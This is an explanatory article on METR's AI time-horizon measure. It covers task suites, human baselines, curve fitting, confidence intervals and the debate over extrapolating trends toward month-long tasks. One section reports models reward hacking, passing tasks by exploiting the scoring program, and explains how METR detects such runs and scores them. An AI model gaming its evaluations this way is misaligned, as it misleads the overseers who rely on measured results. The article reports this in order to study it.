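# Extrapolating the length of tasks AI agents can complete: how the forecasts are made and how far to trust them

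## What is being extrapolated, and the steps of a forecast

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the time a skilled person needs for tasks at the limit of what the model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its researchers plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found roughly exponential growth. Forecasters have since extended the curve from tasks of minutes and hours to tasks of weeks, months and years to estimate when AI systems could take over much of software engineering, including the engineering of new AI systems.

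Ordinary benchmarks do not allow a long-term chart of AI progress, because models soon reach near-perfect scores and researchers then write harder tests whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a set of separate lines with nothing to draw a long-term trend through. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the resulting chart with Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a chip kept doubling, and reports that Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing or speeding up.

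### What a time horizon is

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. In one of its tasks, a programmer has to write a script that converts data from one file format to another, inferring the rules from a few example files. This takes a person 56 minutes. A model with a 50% time horizon of about an hour has roughly even odds of completing tasks of that length. The other tasks range from picking out the shell script among four file names (3 seconds), to fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), to making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster (8 hours).

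To find a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A model that succeeds half the time across a group of tasks doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, describes an agent (a model equipped with tools and able to act over many steps) built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

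The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go that would take a person several attempts. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. An agent could spend days on a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, but METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have divided the problems among themselves.

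The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. An eight-hour horizon refers to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project can do in eight hours; an experienced employee would get more done. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored this way. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors adds that horizons on visual computer tasks, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. He also warns that a doubled horizon doesn't mean twice as much automation, because an AI system that fails half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to repair.

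### The finding and the projection of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 frontier models (those among the most capable when released) from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had just released, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon of the best models had a doubling time of about seven months. Extending this trend "naively", Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would exceed one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

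Such a date comes from counting doublings. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, which takes between seven and eight doublings. At seven months each, these take about four and a half years, so counting from early 2025 gives a date in the second half of 2029, inside the projected window. If a doubling took four months, the same increase would take 31 months and end in autumn 2027. Even if all the measured horizons were ten times too long, the date would slip by only a little over three seven-month doublings, or just under two years. This is why the METR note gives more weight to the slope of the trend than to the horizon of any single model.

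The revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) changed the figures slightly, putting the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days) and the arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Both versions make this projection on the condition that the results carry over to real software work. Many readers dropped the condition and took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts objects that the study has little bearing on when such AI will arrive, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

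*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that month. If the horizon had doubled every seven months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have doubled three times by then, to just under seven hours.

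### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a horizon of 1 hour becomes 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours at equal intervals. On a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, this growth is a straight line. Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so the line bends upward. If the doubling times shrink fast enough, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called hyperbolic growth. A saturating curve, such as the S-shaped logistic, looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling.

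The table below shows three hypothetical horizons, in hours. Each starts at one hour and first doubles in about six months. The exponential horizon keeps doubling at that pace. For the superexponential horizon, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The saturating horizon has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Months elapsed | Exponential | Superexponential | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
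| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 24 | 16 | 29 | 14 |
| 36 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 48 | 256 | about 40,000 | 72 |

After a year, the three horizons are within about 10% of one another, a difference much smaller than the error in real measurements. The METR note puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) pointed this out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artifact. In the table, the superexponential and saturating horizons differ by only a factor of two after two years. After four years, the saturating horizon is 72 hours, while the superexponential one is about twenty years of full-time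 work and reaches infinity in month 60.

The slope of a trend across many models is more certain than the time horizon of any one model, because errors in the horizon estimates are correlated. A task suite that happens to contain easy tasks, for example, raises all the estimates. The ceiling of a saturating curve is harder to estimate. METR notes that when only the early part of a logistic curve is available, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings.

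### The steps of a forecast

A forecast from these data has seven steps. Some forecasters skip a few of them, and their forecasts then depend on an assumption nobody has examined.

1. Measure the horizons of a series of models. This requires a task suite (a fixed set of tasks), human baselines (the times that skilled people took to complete them) and repeated attempts by each model. The suite must also contain tasks that the newest models fail. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

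2. Choose a success rate. Besides the 50% time horizon METR reports an 80% time horizon, the same measure at 80% probability of success. Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly five times shorter, with a similar doubling time. A stricter standard therefore moves a milestone to a later date even where the slope of the trend stays the same.

3. Fit a trend. The usual method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, and to read the doubling time off its slope. The forecaster has to decide which models and which years to include. On the 2024 models alone, Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 143 days instead of 207.

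4. Choose a curve for the years ahead. A good fit to the past leaves this open, and the stakes are large. In the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley, one parameter governs how superexponential the growth will be. According to the note for METR, changing that parameter can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder", the group's term for an AI system that automates coding, from 2028 to 2050.

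5. Examine the causes. A line through release dates contains no explanation of why horizons grow. The forecaster has to ask whether the computing power and the better algorithms behind past growth will keep coming at the same rate, and whether AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors.

6. Check the trend against real work and the past record. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers one comparison: between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of agents on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. That is fast improvement, but it leaves the agents short of even odds on tasks far below a work week. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one of them models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated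 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The past record is the other half of the check: how earlier extrapolations turned out, in AI and in other technologies.

7. State the forecast so that others can later mark it right or wrong. "AI will do month-long projects by 2030" leaves room for dispute. "The 50% time horizon on METR's suite will reach 167 hours by the end of 2030, with a probability of 70%" leaves much less, provided that METR still has a suite able to measure it. Very long horizons need more definition still. The METR note asks whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or doing it with no help at all, and answers that METR's tasks, none of which involve an exchange with a person, cannot settle the matter.

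### Four views of the curve

METR originally extrapolated a steady exponential and still does, because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing and because an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. The AI Futures Project expects superexponential growth. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as Naam recounts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, models complete tasks several months long by late 2026 and tasks more than a year long by the end of 2027. Ge and colleagues argue for a saturating curve, on which growth levels off. Witkin and Naam argue that the measure cannot support the forecast at all. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. Naam objects that agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed only on far shorter tasks in real research.

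With more data points, one of the three curves will eventually fit better than the others. But more data will not resolve Witkin and Naam's objection to the vertical axis, because a longer and cleaner series of horizons on the same kind of tasks would still consist of benchmark results.

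## Measuring how long a task a model can complete

Each step in calculating a time horizon involves choices, and a few of them move the answer a long way.

### Building the tasks and timing people

A task consists of written instructions, a place to submit the result and a program that scores it. TH1, the March 2025 task suite, has 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions, take between one and 30 seconds, and METR wrote them so that it could measure models from before 2023. According to Kwa and colleagues, a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common open-source package, and the shortest tasks that could stand alone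 as economically relevant projects take about an hour.

METR mostly writes tasks that current models fail but that models might manage within a year or two. This keeps the suite useful, but METR acknowledges in a January 2026 note on the method's limits that this practice may bias the selection of tasks. Many tasks come in families of similar tasks. To stop a large family from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of four counts half as much as a task on its own.

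Next, METR times how long people take to finish each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. People often failed the longer tasks. Only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

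METR counts only successful attempts towards a task's length and combines their times using the geometric mean. If three people finish a task in 32, 64 and 128 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, which is 64 minutes. The ordinary average is about 75 minutes, because it gives more weight to one very slow person. METR instead gives every RE-Bench task a fixed length of eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

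### Running the model and fitting the curve

A model needs a scaffold to attempt the tasks, which is software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with the computer. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on the main set. Kwa and colleagues did eight runs per task, and by 2026 METR was doing six, each with a limit on running time and on the amount of text the model could process. These roughly 1,000 runs, with the necessary restarts and checks, usually take one to two weeks.

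METR records each run as a success or a failure and fits this equation to the results, where p is the model's probability of success and t is the time the task takes people:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number a reflects how capable the model is, and b is how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b).

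Suppose an invented model makes ten attempts at each of four tasks, with these results:

| Human time (minutes) | log₂ of human time | Successes in 10 attempts | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 4 | 7 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 6 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 8 | 1 | 0.09 |

The best-fitting values are a = 3.8 and b = 0.76. Dividing a by b gives 5, and 2 to the power 5 is 32, so the model has a 50% time horizon of 32 minutes. None of the four tasks takes 32 minutes, because the horizon is a point on the fitted curve, between the tasks the model usually completes and the ones it usually fails. The same curve crosses 80% at about nine minutes.

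The horizon depends as much on the human times as on the model's results. If the two longer tasks had taken people twice as long, 128 and 512 minutes, the same successes and failures would give a horizon of 45 minutes.

### From TH1 to TH2

By late 2025 the best models were completing so many of TH1's tasks that too few hard ones remained. TH1.1, the January 2026 suite, has 228 tasks, with more than twice as many of eight hours or longer as TH1. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. It left out the others because companies had withdrawn them, they needed major scaffold changes, or they were far from the frontier when released. The new estimates mostly fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones, which is some evidence that the horizons don't depend heavily on the exact selection of tasks. This evidence isn't independent, because the two suites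 share many tasks.

Adding long tasks is easier than timing people on them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They report that the 228 tasks belong to 79 families and that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks (about 66), METR had no valid human baseline, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate of the length instead. In TH1, Kwa and colleagues had relied on estimates for 21 tasks, or about one in eight.

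Every task suite also limits how long a horizon it can measure. If a model succeeds on most of even the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length where the suite has few or no tasks, so the estimate depends on a handful of failures. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It gave this warning when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

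TH2, the suite of November 2026, raises this ceiling. Faisal reports that it adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set. He also reports a work-week horizon for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which TH1.1 could not have measured because 40 hours is longer than any task in that suite. The figure therefore depends on how accurately METR knows the lengths of its new tasks. If most of those lengths are expert estimates, as they were for the earlier long tasks, any error in them would carry directly into the newest horizons. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

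### How wide the confidence intervals are

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. Each repetition randomly selects task families, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. After thousands of repetitions (Kwa and colleagues used 10,000), the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval.

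For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite has few tasks that the model reliably fails. When a random sample of the tasks leaves out most of those, the curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

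Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the errors in their measured horizons are correlated. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Headlines about a new record horizon are often based on a difference of about that size.

### Errors the intervals leave out

The bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but keeps each task's human time fixed. It therefore can't account for errors in the human times or for the effect of choosing one reasonable method over another.

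If METR used the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, its average task times would be about 25% longer. That is about a third of a doubling, which would bring a forecast milestone forward by roughly ten weeks if horizons double every seven months. METR also ignores the time people spent on failed baselines, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Counting this time would lengthen the measured times, since a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours.

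METR's choice of contractors has the opposite effect, making the horizons longer. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks faster, and so would people who already know the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much knowing the project matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. The AI agents performed as their horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times. A horizon of five hours could therefore correspond to an hour or less of work by someone who knows the code well.

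Errors that affect some models more than others are worse for a forecast, because they change the slope of the trend. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction shortened the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which made the trend slightly less steep. METR gave this as an example of how the results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models complete more of the suite.

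### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

Some models pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for these runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

The horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose the invented model cheated to get a passing score in four of its ten attempts at the longest task (256 minutes), and the table counts those four as failures. That scoring gives the horizon of 32 minutes. Discarding the four runs raises it slightly, to just under 35 minutes. Counting them as successes raises it to 78 minutes, because the model then appears to complete half its attempts at that task.

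For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest value is more than 23 times the lowest, which is over four and a half doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at seven months per doubling. The two higher values are also far above the 16-hour limit, so neither would be reliable even if everyone agreed on how to score the runs.

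One reason to count a run in which the model cheated as a failure is that a user who wants working software gains nothing from a run that only fooled the scoring program. But the model might have completed the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, so counting these runs as failures may understate what it can do. Discarding them avoids the decision but loses data on the tasks where models cheat, and the suite already has few long tasks.

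### Are equal multiples equal gains?

In METR's equation, each doubling of a task's length lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 AI models' results on the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

They replaced log₂(t) in the equation with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 models share the same spline. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model and found no improvement. Kwa had favoured a more flexible curve in principle, but he thought the suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Sharing one spline among all the models largely avoids that problem.

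Their second version adds item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It jointly estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of which students answered which questions correctly. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, through the shared spline, but also on its family and its own features, so two tasks that both take people an hour can differ in difficulty for a model.

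This version also allows for repeated runs on the same task tending to agree. If the runs were independent, METR's kind of equation would predict that a model would succeed in all its runs on a task, or fail in all of them, in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%. Further runs on the same task therefore add less information than independent runs would, and running a model more often can't make up for having too few tasks.

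To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, fitted each method on four of them and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their methods did better on all 12 than a version of METR's equation in which every model has the same b. That version did better than METR's published method on 11. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The methods gave nearly the same curves for the strongest models, so the result does little to change the most recent horizons.

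The spline relating human time to difficulty for AI models is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks at the two ends of this range are about equally difficult for models, although one takes people 15 times as long as the other. Outside the range, difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. A slight gain in capability can therefore raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance on METR's chart as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold, but the first is much easier.

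Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The equation used to fit the horizons doesn't include release dates, so it can't have produced the trend by itself. Their estimates of the models' abilities, once rescaled, also almost match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's chart therefore appears to track a real and steady rise in ability, but the conversion of that ability into hours of human work is less well supported.

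For a forecast of month-long tasks, this conversion matters more than the flat stretch. Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it stays straight. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be about equally difficult for AI, horizons will pass through that range quickly even if ability keeps improving at the same pace. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon will seem to stall. Either could be mistaken for a change in the speed of AI progress when the cause is the makeup of the tasks. They also assume that the tasks represent real work, which other critics dispute.

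### What METR's authors still defend

In the note, Kwa stands by the slope of the long-run trend and the projection that AI agents will complete month-long tasks around 2030, but not by the exact horizon of any single model.

Kwa's main reason is the range of the data. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, or nearly 12 doublings. If the horizon at either end were off by a whole doubling, the average pace between those two models would change by less than a tenth. He adds that random errors in the human times had minimal effect when METR simulated them, and that even errors that grow with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much.

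This defence applies to the long-run slope and is much weaker for recent changes in it. The horizon doubles only a few times in a single year, so a modest error can make that year's growth look faster or slower than it was. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the most serious version of this problem. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, and these tasks determine the horizons of the newest models. If METR's estimates of the lengths of these tasks are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

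## Projecting at higher success rates

Extending the 50% trend to month-long tasks gives the date when a model would still fail half of them. That can be good enough if a program can easily check each result, because a user can discard the failures and try again. But METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot. The forecast date for "AI that does month-long projects" therefore depends on the success rate required.

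Forecasters can convert a date for one success rate into a date for another by using the ratio between the two time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of up to 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%, about a quarter as long. Quadrupling takes two doublings, so at seven months per doubling, the 80% time horizon reaches any given length about 14 months after the 50% time horizon. Ord (2025) makes this calculation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assuming that both horizons double at the same pace. The early data supported that assumption, with doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

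### A half-life for AI agents

Ord also proposed a rule that covers every success rate. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its chance of success then halves whenever the task gets longer by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive sample halves over each half-life. That amount is the 50% time horizon, T50, and the chance of completing a task of length t is:

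S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Setting S(t) equal to a success rate p gives a horizon of T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The table shows the horizon at each success rate and how long it would take to reach the current 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 4 months per doubling |
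|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 38 months |

Ord suggests that the risk is constant because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work often can't do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both. It would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same pace, since halving the risk per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate.

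### Testing the rule on METR's results

The rule can be tested against the 80% horizons that METR publishes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relays METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the rule | 80% horizon reported by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
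| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction is too high for all four models, and the gap widens as the models improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so it lags by 3.4 doublings, or about two years if each doubling takes seven months. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly than extrapolations predict.

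Some of the gap may come from METR's fitting procedure. METR reads both horizons off a single curve with only two parameters, so better results on hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Failures on very easy tasks flatten it too. In METR's March 2026 note, Alexander Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

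Barry also found that a curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted held-out results. On that curve, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for all models, so the widening gap in the table would disappear. A forecaster therefore shouldn't extrapolate the widening as a separate trend.

All four of METR's 80% horizons in the table fall within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. This is another reason for caution, because growth within that range is a poor guide to growth beyond it.

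### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) allowed the risk of failure to change during a task. He fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

At k = 1 this is the half-life rule. The risk per minute falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had a lower risk overall but not a lower k. Ord had already noticed in 2025 that people do better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, while a half-life of 1.5 hours predicts less than 1% success at 12 hours.

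In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk because k was significantly below 1 for every model. With k at 0.6, which Ord takes as typical, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon instead of 32%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's estimate of 27 minutes than the 93 minutes given by the half-life rule. Matching METR's estimate exactly would require a k of about 0.48. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, and was puzzled when Hamilton's fit gave it about the same k as the other models.

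The choice of curve matters far more at a 99% success rate. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the half-life rule gives a 99% horizon of just under 9 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 30 seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull fits put the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of what METR's logistic curve gives. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, which would take about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months.

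METR's data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. The two nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success and differ clearly only at the extremes, where failures or successes are rare. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks.

### Differences between tasks can look like a falling risk

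METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones rather than observing the same task at several lengths. Some tasks are harder for AI than others of the same length, and Ord had warned in a 2025 footnote that this variation alone could make the risk appear to fall.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and its half-life is four hours on the easy ones and 15 minutes on the hard ones. Within each task, its risk of failure per minute is constant. The agent succeeds on 84% of easy one-hour tasks and 6% of hard ones, or 45% overall. If a single constant risk applied to all tasks, it would succeed on 20% of two-hour tasks (45% of 45%). It actually succeeds on 36%, because it still completes 71% of the easy ones. Someone who saw only the overall figures would conclude that the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first.

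Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that every Weibull curve with k below 1 could arise from such a mixture of tasks with constant risks. Each such curve could even arise from tasks in which the risk rises. We therefore can't conclude from Hamilton's values of k that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. In the example, the agent's chance of completing a one-hour task in both of two runs is also 36%, the same as its chance of completing a two-hour task in one run. With a constant risk, two separate hours carry the same total risk as two hours in a row. If the risk fell during a task, the two-hour run would succeed more often than both one-hour runs would, and if the risk rose, it would succeed less often. Zhao therefore measures how much longer a task has to be for success in one run to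 be as likely as success in both runs of the original. Exactly twice as long means a constant risk, more than twice means a falling risk, and less than twice means a rising one.

In METR's public data, no model's 95% confidence interval is entirely above a doubling, so the repeated runs give no evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in TH1, the intervals are entirely below a doubling, which suggests the risk rises. The result is weaker in TH1.1. When Zhao used only tasks with human baselines, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below a doubling.

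All this assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Even if both hold, the result might mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. To test this, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, though Zhao checked the proofs personally.

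METR's curve averages over easy and hard tasks, so a forecaster can estimate when agents will complete tasks of a given length 80% of the time without knowing whether they fail by chance or because particular tasks are too hard for them. The distinction matters more to a user who plans to retry failed tasks. If a task is too hard for an agent, a second attempt will usually fail too.

### Are the published 80% horizons ten times too long?

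The same variation between tasks led Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, to claim that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by about a factor of ten. Moss reanalyzed the TH1.1 data with a Bayesian version of item-response theory. When one-hour tasks vary in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean either typical success, which is the model's chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or marginal success, which is its average chance across all one-hour tasks, including the unusually hard ones.

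Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, 98% on an easier one and 25% on one that is harder by the same amount. Its typical success rate is 80%, but its marginal rate, the average across the three, is only 68%, because an easier task can raise the chance by at most 20 percentage points while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. At 50% the gains and losses cancel, so the two rates agree. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical success and 0.8 minutes for marginal success. METR's figure was 15 minutes. The marginal horizon is the one to use when the difficulty of a task is unknown.

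Moss had assumed that METR reports typical success. A METR researcher replied in the comments that its method is closer to marginal success, because it fits the curve to every run on every task of a given length and never calculates an average difficulty. METR's 80% horizon for the model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, was by then 42 minutes. Moss's figures were 110 minutes for typical success and 5 minutes for marginal success. Moss conceded that METR's method doesn't measure typical success but doubted that it measures marginal success either.

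A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, also based on marginal success, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They suspected that the result differed from Moss's because of tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, which included about 25 of the 30 longest. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. In his note, Barry also concludes that errors in task lengths make METR's 80% horizons too short, perhaps by about 20%, although he is very unsure of that figure. Moss's tenfold correction is therefore doubtful, and METR's figures may even be too low.

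If Moss is right, the effect on a forecast is moderate. On Moss's exponential trend, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and reaches one month in September 2028 at 50% success. At 80% success, it reaches one month in February 2029 for typical success and October 2030 for marginal success. The 20-month gap between the two 80% dates is longer than the gap of about a year in the post's summary, but it shrinks to 11 months on one of Moss's superexponential trends.

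### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

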